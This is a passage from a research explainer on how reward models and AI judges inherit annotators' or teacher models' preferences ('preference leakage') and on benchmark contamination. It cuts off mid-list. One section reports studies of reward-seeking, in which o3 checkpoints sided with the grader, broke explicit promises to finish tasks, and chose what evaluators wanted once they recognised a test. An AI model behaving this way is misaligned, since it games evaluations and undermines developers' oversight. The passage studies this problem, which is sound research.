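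In the other experiment, the researchers hired separate contractors who produced no training data and asked them to compare the finished models' answers. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training contractors did. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that their models "aren't simply overfitting to the preferences of our training labelers".

A win rate is an insensitive measure of differences in taste between annotators. When one model wins 85% of comparisons, judges can disagree about many individual answers and still agree on the winner. *Whose Gold?* (2026) illustrates this with MultiPref, in which experts and crowdworkers judged the same answers from six models. The two pools disagreed substantially on individual comparisons but ranked the six models identically. With ten models to rank, the same amount of disagreement would have a 0.86 probability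 of changing the order. Comparisons by InstructGPT's held-out contractors might have been more informative if the two models had been nearly equal in quality.

The held-out contractors were also fairly similar to the training contractors. They came from the same vendors, although they skipped the screening test. The training contractors had passed that test, which partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The test and the chat room would both make contractors more alike, yet the new group agreed with one another more often than the training group did (77.3% against 72.6%). The experiments therefore support a claim about other contractors of this kind working from similar instructions, but not about the public. Ouyang and colleagues called the second experiment preliminary and asked for work on broader groups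 of users.

### When annotators write the questions

Geva and colleagues studied three datasets whose annotators wrote text as well as labelling it. OpenBookQA annotators wrote a science question and its wrong answers based on a given fact. CommonsenseQA annotators wrote questions about everyday knowledge. MNLI annotators read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on each dataset.

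The researchers first added an annotator identifier to every example. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, which would not be expected if annotators were interchangeable, though the rise on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12). They then removed every example by certain annotators from the training data. In one version, the test set contained examples from five annotators who had each written only a few, and the researchers compared the score with that of a random split of the same size.

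| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier | Change with five unseen annotators (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The OpenBookQA test sets had only roughly 45 to 130 questions each, so the individual figures are noisy. Still, the score dropped by a large amount for all five sets of annotators, with an average drop of 16.7 points. Guessing among four answers scores 25%. If the model scored near its usual 52% on the random splits, it lost about 60% of its accuracy above chance, compared with an eighth for the InstructGPT reward models. On the other two datasets, the score fell in about half the cases and rose in the rest.

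A model could exploit annotators' habits only if it could tell annotators apart. Geva and colleagues tested this by training BERT to predict whether an example was written by one of the five most productive annotators or by someone else, and if by one of the five, which one. They scored the predictions with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA annotators and was 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. It stayed below 0.5 for MNLI.

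A model's score may instead drop because the held-out annotators wrote harder questions. This is a concern when one person wrote the whole test set. When Geva and colleagues held out one prolific OpenBookQA annotator at a time, the change in score ranged from −13.5 to +8.2 points, presumably because some people write easier questions than others.

They therefore ran a further test to see whether accuracy was lower on a held-out annotator because that annotator's questions were harder or because the model hadn't been trained on that annotator's examples. They moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the annotator's examples into the training data and removed other examples to keep its size constant. This should raise accuracy sharply only if the missing examples were the problem. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for every one of the top five annotators. On MNLI it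 hardly changed, so the differences between annotators there seem to be mostly differences in difficulty.

The test doesn't separate an annotator's style from their choice of subject. Someone who writes forty questions about magnets would produce the same jump in score as someone with a distinctive way of phrasing wrong answers. Either way, a model scores higher on a random split because it has seen that person's examples in training. Geva and colleagues recommended using different annotators for the training and test sets.

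### Shared and personal preferences

A simple model explains why the InstructGPT gap was so much smaller. Suppose that annotator a values answer x at

U_a(x) = S(x) + P_a(x)

where S is the part that everyone shares, such as a liking for correct answers, and P_a is the annotator's personal part, such as a liking for bullet points. Personal parts are stable, unrelated between people, and average out to zero across the population.

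Some differences between annotators don't affect pairwise comparisons. An annotator who rates everything ten points too high adds the same amount to both answers, so their order stays the same. Raj (2026) proves in *PEBS* that correcting for each person's offset and scale can't change which answer ranks higher, as long as the scale is positive. Raj tested the correction on PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the replies. The correction reduced the error in predicting people's numerical ratings by 8.58% and left pairwise accuracy unchanged. The P in the model therefore only covers tastes that change the order of two answers.

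A standard reward model gives an answer one score, whoever is judging. As Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out, this amounts to assuming a single user with the population's average preferences. If A annotators contribute equally, the best such score is

r(x) = S(x) + [P_1(x) + P_2(x) + … + P_A(x)] / A

so the reward model keeps 1/A of each annotator's personal part. With two annotators it keeps half. With one, as when a single AI model supplies all the judgements, it keeps everything. With the 32 or so contractors in four of the five InstructGPT groups, it keeps about 3%, and its advantage with those contractors should be very small.

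The contractors' agreement rate gives an estimate of how small a model's advantage with its training annotators should be. If preferences have a bell-shaped distribution, two people whose preferences have a correlation of ρ will agree on a share 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π of comparisons. An agreement rate of 72.6% then implies a correlation of 0.65, so shared preferences account for 65% of the variation and personal preferences for at most 35%. Under these assumptions, a reward model that scores 72.4% with the 32 annotators it was trained on should score about 72.0% with new ones.

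The actual gap was 2.8 points, roughly six times the predicted one. The prediction would be even smaller if some of the contractors' disagreement came from carelessness rather than taste. Averaging therefore explains why the gap was small compared with OpenBookQA's, but something else must have contributed to it. The model may have memorised comparisons, or the contractors may have contributed very unequally. If one person supplies a third of the comparisons, the average retains a third of their personal part. But unequal shares alone would produce a 2.8-point gap only if the data were as concentrated as if four or five people had produced all of it.

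The remaining possible explanation is that the text contained clues to who was judging. A reward model can learn that certain kinds of prompts go with a preference for bullet points, even if it doesn't represent annotators at all. In that case the share it keeps is larger than 1/A. This share equals the probability that someone who knew every annotator's habits could assign to the correct annotator after reading the text. It is 1/A if the text contains no clues and 1 if the text identifies the annotator with certainty.

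A minority of prompts could outweigh the rest if they revealed who was judging the answers. InstructGPT's contractors wrote a fifth of the prompts themselves. If they had also judged the answers to their own prompts, and the reward model had always identified who wrote them, it would have kept 0.2 + 0.8/32, or about 23%, of the average personal part, which is enough to produce the whole gap. Perfect identification is implausible, and it is unclear how often contractors judged their own prompts.

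Geva and colleagues' results mostly fit the idea that annotators matter more to a model's score when they are easier to recognise. On MNLI, annotators were hard to recognise and knowing who they were helped little. OpenBookQA had a dominant, recognisable annotator, and scores dropped sharply on unseen annotators. CommonsenseQA is a partial exception. Its annotators were the easiest to recognise, but scores rose in some tests with five unseen annotators and fell in others, with standard deviations of 7 to 11 points.

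The number of annotators also limits how well a reward model's training score predicts its performance on the population. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the difference for m annotators with n comparisons each. When m is large, it is roughly

√[(2g/m) × (W/n + B)]

Here W is how much the reward model's error varies within one annotator's comparisons, B is how much the average error varies between annotators, and g depends only on the confidence level. More comparisons from the same people reduce the first term but not B, so some error remains however large n becomes. If W is 0.20, B is 0.01, and the budget covers 10,000 comparisons, the bound is about 3.6 times as wide with 40 annotators judging 250 comparisons each as with 10,000 annotators judging one each. Barreto and colleagues accept that one comparison per person is often impractical.

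### Preference data with prompts from the annotators

The InstructGPT result is a poor guide to datasets in which annotators write all the prompts, such as Meta's data for Llama 2 and Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), because every comparison in them contains clues to who the annotator is. A conversation with several turns contains more clues than a single question. A reward model trained on such data could therefore keep a share of the personal part well above 1/A.

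A loss as large as OpenBookQA's 60% is unlikely in preference data, however. OpenBookQA's annotators wrote the wrong answers as well as the questions, so their habits were in the text that the model had to choose between. In preference data, language models usually write the answers, so an annotator's habits appear only in the prompt. Those habits help a reward model only if it also connects them with that person's taste in replies. Some annotators may write recognisable prompts but make ordinary choices, in which case recognising them would not improve the model's score.

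So the mechanism should apply to Anthropic's data, but neither experiment measured how large its effect is there. A quick first check would be to repeat the recognition test by training a classifier to predict the annotator from the prompt alone. If it does no better than guessing, the text contains little the reward model could use to recognise annotators. If it does well, a test with held-out annotators would still be needed to show whether the reward model benefits. Both checks need annotator identifiers, which the organisation that collected the data may still have even if the public version lacks them.

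### Shortcuts that many annotators share

Holding out annotators can't expose a shortcut that most annotators take, because the held-out annotators will usually take it too. Holding out patients can't expose a confound such as age for the same reason. In the model above, a common shortcut is part of S.

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) studied the shortcuts taken by 73 people who wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short passages. They recorded signs of low effort, such as finishing quickly, typing little, copying from the passage, or writing the correct answer before the wrong ones. Several of these signs correlated with lower scores on the cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong.

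The researchers then trained models on the third of annotators who relied most on a given shortcut, and tested them on the other annotators' questions. Accuracy was 83.4% to 87.3%, depending on the shortcut. Models trained on a random selection of annotators and tested on the others reached 86.6% to 88.6%. The models trained on shortcut-reliant annotators did worse on six of seven measures and averaged 2.4 points lower across all seven.

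The same experiment included ordinary random splits. Averaged over the seven comparisons, holding out random annotators made practically no difference to accuracy, which contradicts Malaviya and colleagues' statement that they replicate the finding of Geva and colleagues. The training sets had only 332 to 415 questions, so most of the models' ability must have come from earlier training, and they had little chance to learn individual annotators' habits. Which annotators were in the training data mattered more here than whether the same people were in the test data.

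*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked in a dataset of harm ratings for a small group of bad annotators who could be the source of shortcuts, by measuring how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of unreliable annotators. A developer who wanted to remove the unreliable ones would therefore have to choose a somewhat arbitrary cutoff.

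Reward models can also pick up stylistic habits from preference data and exaggerate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models use for training. When only one of the two answers had a given feature, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time if the feature was a list or similar structure, and 54.4% of the time if it was jargon.

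To test what reward models had learned from this, the researchers rewrote answers to have more of a single feature (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork data and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with the human ones. The reward models' preference for structure was largely harmless, since the human judges shared it. For jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs.

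Testing on held-out annotators would probably not reveal that a reward model overrates jargon. In ordinary comparisons, jargon tends to come with other differences between the answers, so a reward model that overrates it can still pick the answer people prefer for other reasons. Bharadwaj and colleagues found the problem by isolating jargon from those differences. It becomes serious when a policy is trained against the reward model and learns to use jargon because it raises the reward.

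As a remedy, they added training comparisons in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated version of the feature. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, although it rose slightly for structure and flattery. Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models, barely changed, which suggests that the benchmark is not very sensitive to such biases. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) reports another correction, after which reward scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery.

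### Tests with unseen annotators since 2025

Few published tests from 2025 and 2026 seem to repeat OpenAI's comparison with a newer reward model. Raj comes close, having trained a seven-billion-parameter reward model on data from 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others, with 64.00% accuracy. This is a valid score for new people, but there is no matching score for new conversations with the 1,113 training participants. Raj reports 68.34% elsewhere, but for a different selection of participants and comparisons, so the difference between the two figures does not measure leakage.

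Most other work with unseen people aims to build reward models that adapt to each user. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a small set of basic reward functions from known users and represents each new user as a weighted mixture of them, using a few of the new user's own comparisons to find the weights. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) divides users equally into "seen" and "unseen", and in a dataset of Reddit summaries each unseen user supplies 50 comparisons before the test. These scores show how quickly a model can learn a person's taste, but they overestimate how well it would predict the preferences of someone who has given no feedback.

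Barreto and colleagues distinguish generalising to new comparisons from known annotators from generalising to new annotators, and they tested the second on 500 held-out users. Those users were simulated, each with a like or dislike for 13 features of a text. An ordinary reward model predicted their choices better when the population's tastes were more alike, which is consistent with the shared-plus-personal model. The personalised version predicted about 70% of choices correctly after ten examples from each new user. Simulated tastes can help check a theory, but they can't show how much real annotators differ.

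Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) compared seen and unseen annotators in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, using ratings of toxicity, safety, politeness, offensiveness and doctors' communication rather than preference data. They split the data by text, not by annotator. The overlap in annotators between the training and test sets was 85% to 92% on four datasets and 40% on the toxicity data, which has 17,172 annotators. Their model matched or beat most of its rivals on both groups. However, they averaged the ratings of each text before scoring this comparison. Averaging cancels much of the difference between individual annotators, so even a model that had learned their habits might score little higher with the annotators it was trained on.

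Few tests exist, partly because suitable data is scarce. *Whose Gold?* notes that HelpSteer2, a popular preference dataset, has no annotator identities, and that no two PRISM participants ever judged the same item. Demographic labels can't replace annotator identities. Raj tested whether six characteristics, including age, education and politics, predicted how far a person's ratings were above or below average. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation.

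*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) splits its data in a way that would suit a test for leakage. One part has known users with new prompts, another has new users with known prompts, and a third has new users with new prompts. The researchers use the second part to learn the new users' preferences. If someone instead scored an ordinary reward model on the first and third parts, the prompts would be new in both and only the users would differ.

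MultiPref would allow an even closer match, because it records who made each of its four judgements per comparison. A researcher could train a reward model on judgements from half of the annotators, then test it on new comparisons that people from both halves had judged. The prompts and answers would be identical for the two groups, which would rule out differences in difficulty. *ResponseRank* already leaves some annotators out of its smaller training sets entirely, because it adds one annotator's comparisons after another until it has enough. Its test judgements could be sorted by whether the annotator was in the training set. However, a gap as small as InstructGPT's would be hard to detect, because with 2,000 judgements in each group and accuracy around 70%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, even before allowing for variation between annotators.

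## What happens when the AI judge is related to the AI that made the training data?

Language models now do much of the work that contractors did for InstructGPT. One model writes or compares the answers in the training data, and the same model or a closely related one often judges the finished policy. This is the shared-annotator problem with only one annotator. Because no other annotators' preferences are mixed in, the policy can learn that model's preferences in full and then score higher for them when the same model is the judge.

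Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this problem and measured it. They call the model that makes the training data the generator, and the policy that learns from it the student. A generator and a judge can be related in three ways:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers fine-tuned the other model or trained on its output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions or sizes of GPT, and so usually have a similar design and overlapping training text.

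Preference leakage differs from self-preference, which is a judge's bias toward its own answers. In preference leakage, the judge compares other models' answers, and one of those models learned from the judge or a related model. Developers can prevent self-preference by never letting a model grade its own answers, but this rule doesn't prevent leakage. To spot leakage, they would need to know what data each tested model learned from, and most companies don't publish that. The two biases may still have a common cause. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, and answers from a model that learned from the judge would also be familiar to it.

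### The preference leakage score

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both generators and judges. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on each set of answers, producing three students that differed only in their teacher. They did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They used versions of Mistral and Qwen without instruction tuning, because that tuning might already have included other models' answers.

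The students answered the 500 difficult questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0, another benchmark with an AI judge. For each pair of students, both of their teachers judged the answers. Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The average of the two judges' win rates for that student is

A(i, j) = [W(i, i) + W(i, j)] / 2

and the preference leakage score is

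PLS(i, j) = ½ × { [W(i, i) − A(i, j)] / A(i, j) + [W(j, j) − A(j, i)] / A(j, i) }.

In words, it is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average, itself averaged over the two students. The Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini had these win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
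| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 45.95% | 54.05% |

Each judge scores its own student 9.15 points above that student's average across the two judges. The averages are 45.95 and 54.05, so the increases are 19.9% and 16.9%, and the score is their mean, 18.4%. The judges also disagree about which student is better, so the choice of judge would decide which one a developer released.

When the students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is close to the gap between the judges in percentage points (here 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3). The same gap gives a higher score when the students are unevenly matched. If their averages were 20% and 80%, for example, the score would be 28.6%.

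The score doesn't measure inflation, because it doesn't show which judge is wrong. If people would choose GPT-4o's student 36.8% of the time, GPT-4o's figure is 18.3 points too high. If they would choose it 55.1% of the time, GPT-4o's figure is accurate and Gemini's is too low.

These are the scores for all the pairs, averaged over the two benchmarks. They include a later experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

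| Generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

A score near zero may mean that GPT-4o and Llama judge each other's students without bias, or that both reward the same features in an answer, in which case their shared bias cancels out of the formula. Scores also depend on the judge's instructions. Rewording them raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%, so differences of a few points between conditions mean little.

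### How close the relation is, and how the student learns

In most of their further experiments, Li and colleagues used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. They varied how the generator and judge were related, and again averaged the scores over the two benchmarks.

| Relation between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
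| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

For the inheritance test, the researchers trained fresh copies of Mistral on new data generated by the students. These second-generation students were not trained on any text from GPT-4o or Gemini directly, yet the score was nearly as high as for the first generation. Someone who downloads a dataset generated by a small open model could therefore import GPT-4o's preferences without knowing that GPT-4o was involved.

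For the family test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash made the training data, and other models judged the results. Two close relatives, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave a score of 8.9%, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave 2.8%. Some of this drop may instead be because the older models are weaker judges. If their choices are closer to random, any bias they have will look smaller.

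All of these students learned by copying answers. Li and colleagues also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They first fine-tuned Mistral on text written by people. Mistral then produced two answers to each prompt, GPT-4o or Gemini chose the better one, and the researchers used DPO to train Mistral on those choices. The score averaged 5.2% (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0), about a fifth of the score for copying.

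The DPO result most closely matches the case of human annotators, because the generator only judges answers and writes none of the text. It suggests that most preference leakage comes from the wording and layout of copied answers rather than from judgements. But the result is from one pair of models, and a score of 5.2% is small next to the ten-point change from rewording the judge's instructions. The score may also understate leakage in real pipelines, where the same model may write answers for an early stage of training and compare answers in a later one.

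Developers often mix one model's answers with data from elsewhere. Li and colleagues replaced part of the training set with human-written answers or answers from many other models, leaving 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% from the original generator. The score rose with the generator's share, and they found no clear threshold below which the leakage disappeared. Smaller students tended to have higher scores. With Llama 3 students, for instance, the score fell from 26.8% at one billion parameters to 23.4% at eight billion. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn features that recur in every answer, such as formatting.

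### Do judges recognise their students?

Li and colleagues asked each judge whether an answer came from a model trained on data the judge had generated, and which of two answers did. Accuracy ranged from 29.8% to 53.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Recognising the answers therefore doesn't seem to be why judges favour models trained on their data.

The answers contain enough information to identify the teacher. A BERT classifier, the kind of model Geva and colleagues used to recognise annotators, identified the correct teacher out of three 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing. A judge can respond to the features that distinguish the teachers without connecting them to a source, so hiding the models' names gives no protection.

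### Could the students simply be better?

A judge's high score for its student might be deserved. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that self-preference is hard to measure for a similar reason, since a judge may choose its own text because that text is better. The preference leakage score addresses the simplest version of this objection because both judges see the same pair of answers. If GPT-4o's student were plainly better, Gemini should choose it about as often as GPT-4o does.

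The two judges may, however, have different standards that are both reasonable. Suppose GPT-4o gives higher scores to brief answers and Gemini to detailed ones. A student trained on either judge's data would learn the style that judge prefers and then score highly with it, even though the judge had made no error. Calling either judge biased requires an outside standard, and for claims about what people want, that standard is people's judgement.

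Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority choice. Compared with these human choices, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. This is evidence of real bias, but the order of the three judges is tentative because a win rate from 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

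They also tested whether surface features caused the effect. They had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style, format or wording while keeping the meaning, and they replaced Gemini 1.5 with Gemini 2.0 as a judge.

| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

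Removing style halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini but cut it by less than a quarter for Llama and Gemini. Surface features matter, though the size of their effect is uncertain. Any rewriting by one model makes all the answers more alike, so a fairer baseline would have used answers rewritten without removing any particular feature. The score that remains after rewriting could reflect differences in content, including real differences in quality.

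Leakage was lowest for mathematics questions, which usually have one right answer, and higher for programming and writing. This fits both explanations, since open-ended questions leave more room for bias and for legitimate differences in taste.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similarly models behave, whatever their origins. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real quality, because strong judges resemble other strong models. But the link remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, which is hard to explain if judges only reward correct answers. This control is only partial, since accuracy doesn't cover everything that makes an open-ended answer good. The result means a judge can favour a model even when the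 two have no known relation.

### Judges that learned from a teacher

GPT-4 is expensive to run as a judge, so researchers often fine-tune a smaller open model on its judgements instead. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that these smaller judges learn to favour answers written by GPT-4. They estimated this bias by comparing judges trained on GPT-4's evaluations with judges trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's. They attribute it to GPT-4 often preferring its own answers, a preference the smaller judges learn from its evaluations.

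Here the judge descends from a model whose answers it grades, whereas in the experiment with second-generation students the generator descended from the judge. If that teacher model also wrote a policy's training data, the judge may favour the policy as well, although Liu and colleagues studied the teacher's own answers. The same worry applies to a reward model trained on GPT-4's judgements, since it is also a small model that has learned to imitate GPT-4's choices.

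To remedy this, Liu and colleagues correct both the verdicts and the written feedback in the judge's training data, using an assistant model that isn't biased towards the teacher's answers. This reduced the bias while keeping performance strong on six benchmarks. The method depends on finding such an assistant, which may become harder as more models learn from the same few sources.

### Judges inside the systems they grade

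Search engines and systems that write answers from retrieved documents can use an AI judge as a component, for example to re-order search results or filter training data. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a workshop paper on these systems, accepts that this makes them better, because human assessors also prefer the results, but it objects to grading the improved systems with the same judge.

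Researchers first show that a judge's ratings match people's ratings of the systems available at the time. Builders then put the judge's signal into their systems, and these systems fill the leaderboard. From then on, the judge partly measures how closely a system follows the judge, but it was validated on systems that didn't use its signal. The paper's extreme example defines the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, so BM25 gets a perfect score regardless of how good its results are.

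Developers also use reward models both to train policies and to judge them. When the same reward model does both, as it did for Meta's Llama 2, the improvement may be real, as it is in search, but the score may still exaggerate it.

Li and colleagues found models trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna, on the public leaderboards AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which all used GPT-4 as judge. To estimate the effect on rankings, they compared AlpacaEval 2.0 with LMArena, where members of the public vote. Three sizes of Vicuna ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 Preview, the judge itself, ranked one place higher. Li and colleagues call the impact substantial, but a shift of about one place among some 40 models seems too small to support that, especially without figures for how far unrelated models moved.

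### What if the model learns what its grader wants?

A student can inherit its teacher's style without any information about who will judge it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a grader scores them, could go further and teach the model to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models learn to do this, which they call reward-seeking. It normally can't be seen in a model's behavior, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

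The researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore set the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership values honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The experiment used checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training.

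| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. Models also sided with the grader more as training went on in coding tasks with trivial conflicts, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. There was little change in conflicts between users and developers. The average shift towards the grader was 33 points in another model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 points in a version of it trained to cheat on tests.

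*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so the o3 result may be correct without holding for reinforcement learning in general.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare and test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative. A separate work, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to explore when training favours reward-seeking, and hypothesises that more varied training makes it more likely. One possible reason is that if 100 training environments have graders that reward different things, a habit that suits one grader is rewarded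 in only 1% of the training, while working out what the current grader rewards helps in all of it. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it is very rare at the start.

Neither Apollo study measured how a policy scores when developers test it with its training grader, so any effect on scores is an inference. If a policy acts on what it has learned about the grader, it should score well with that grader whether or not it does what its developers intended. The late o3 checkpoint would pass a test that counted completed tasks, even though it broke promises. Replacing the grader with an unrelated judge should help, unless the policy can predict the new judge's preferences, in which case it may adapt to them too. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the option they thought the evaluators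 wanted.

A developer worried about reward-seeking would therefore need both a new judge and tests in which the grader's apparent preference conflicts with the intended behaviour. Training against many different graders is a natural way to avoid overfitting to one, but it could make reward-seeking more likely if the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* is right.

### Unrelated judges, panels and human checks

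The simplest remedy for preference leakage is to use a judge from another model family. The family experiment supports this, since the score fell from 23.6% to 2.8% as the relation grew more distant, although weaker judges may explain some of the fall. Models from different companies can still be related, because both may have learned from the same third model. Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are independent either. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that models may agree because each reasoned independently, because they saw the same benchmark in training, or because they inherited the same habits.

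Panels of judges reduce biases that their members don't share. Suppose one of three judges is related to the model that made the training data and overstates the student's win rate by 18 points. If the other two are accurate, the average is 6 points too high, and leaving out the related judge would remove the error. If all three learned from the same popular model and have the same bias, the average is still 18 points too high. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites one study in which a panel of small judges from different families followed human ratings better than one large judge. It also cites a study in which two small judges gave very consistent results that correlated only weakly with human ratings, so consistency is a poor reason to trust a judge.

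Li and colleagues tried to correct a related judge instead of replacing it. Using comparisons with human verdicts, they measured how much more often GPT-4's errors favoured the related model than its opponent. The difference was initially 17.8 points. It was 18.3 when they told GPT-4 to be impartial, 18.7 when they used paraphrasing, and 15.6 when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. Only contextual calibration reduced it much, to 7.3, by estimating the bias from a separate set of similar comparisons and adjusting the verdicts. However, the paper describes these data inconsistently. Its main text says that one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4, while its appendix says that the other came from GPT-4 itself. If the appendix is right, the figures may reflect self-preference more than leakage.

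*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that any safeguard built into an AI evaluation can also be built into the systems under test. Builders can train against a panel of judges as easily as against one. The paper therefore calls for fresh human judgements of the current systems in every round, on the grounds that human judgement is the one thing builders cannot build into their systems. That claim is too strong for preference training, where reward models are trained to imitate human judgements. The human check should use people who supplied none of the training comparisons.

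The set of human comparisons also has to be large enough to detect the bias. In the AlpacaEval example, each judge's win rate for its own student was about 9 points above the two judges' average. With 100 human comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 5 points, so a bias of that size could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 points.

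## Do overlapping prompts raise reported scores?

Shared prompts are easier to find than shared preferences, because anyone with both datasets can search one for text from the other. In 2024, reward model developers at Skywork AI and NVIDIA learned that their training data overlapped with the RewardBench test. Both teams removed overlapping prompts and retrained. Skywork's two models gained 0.5 and 0.6 points, and NVIDIA's lost 0.4. These results don't suggest a large effect, but the experiments weren't precise enough to rule out a small one.

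### How test prompts got into the Skywork data

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, whose four main sections contain 2,985 prompts, each with a good answer and a bad one. Most of the prompts come from older collections of chat requests, mathematics problems and programming tasks.

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes two reward models trained on about 80,000 public comparisons. The models ranked first and seventh on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. The benchmark's maintainers then found test prompts in the training data. RewardBench's lead author, under the username natolambert, published the details and the search script in a short online note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

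The note traces the problem to one source, Magpie Ultra. In the Magpie method, developers give a language model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and the model writes the message itself. Nobody supplies any questions, so copied test questions should be rare. But Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote the Magpie Ultra prompts, may have seen some of the test prompts in its own training and reproduced them. Some of RewardBench's prompts had come from Alpaca, a popular training set, by way of another benchmark. This explanation is only a suspicion, and Liu and colleagues call the root cause unclear.

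### How the search works

The script looks for runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words that occur in both a test prompt and a training prompt.

1. It takes one of Skywork's sources, such as Magpie Ultra, and collects the first message of each conversation.
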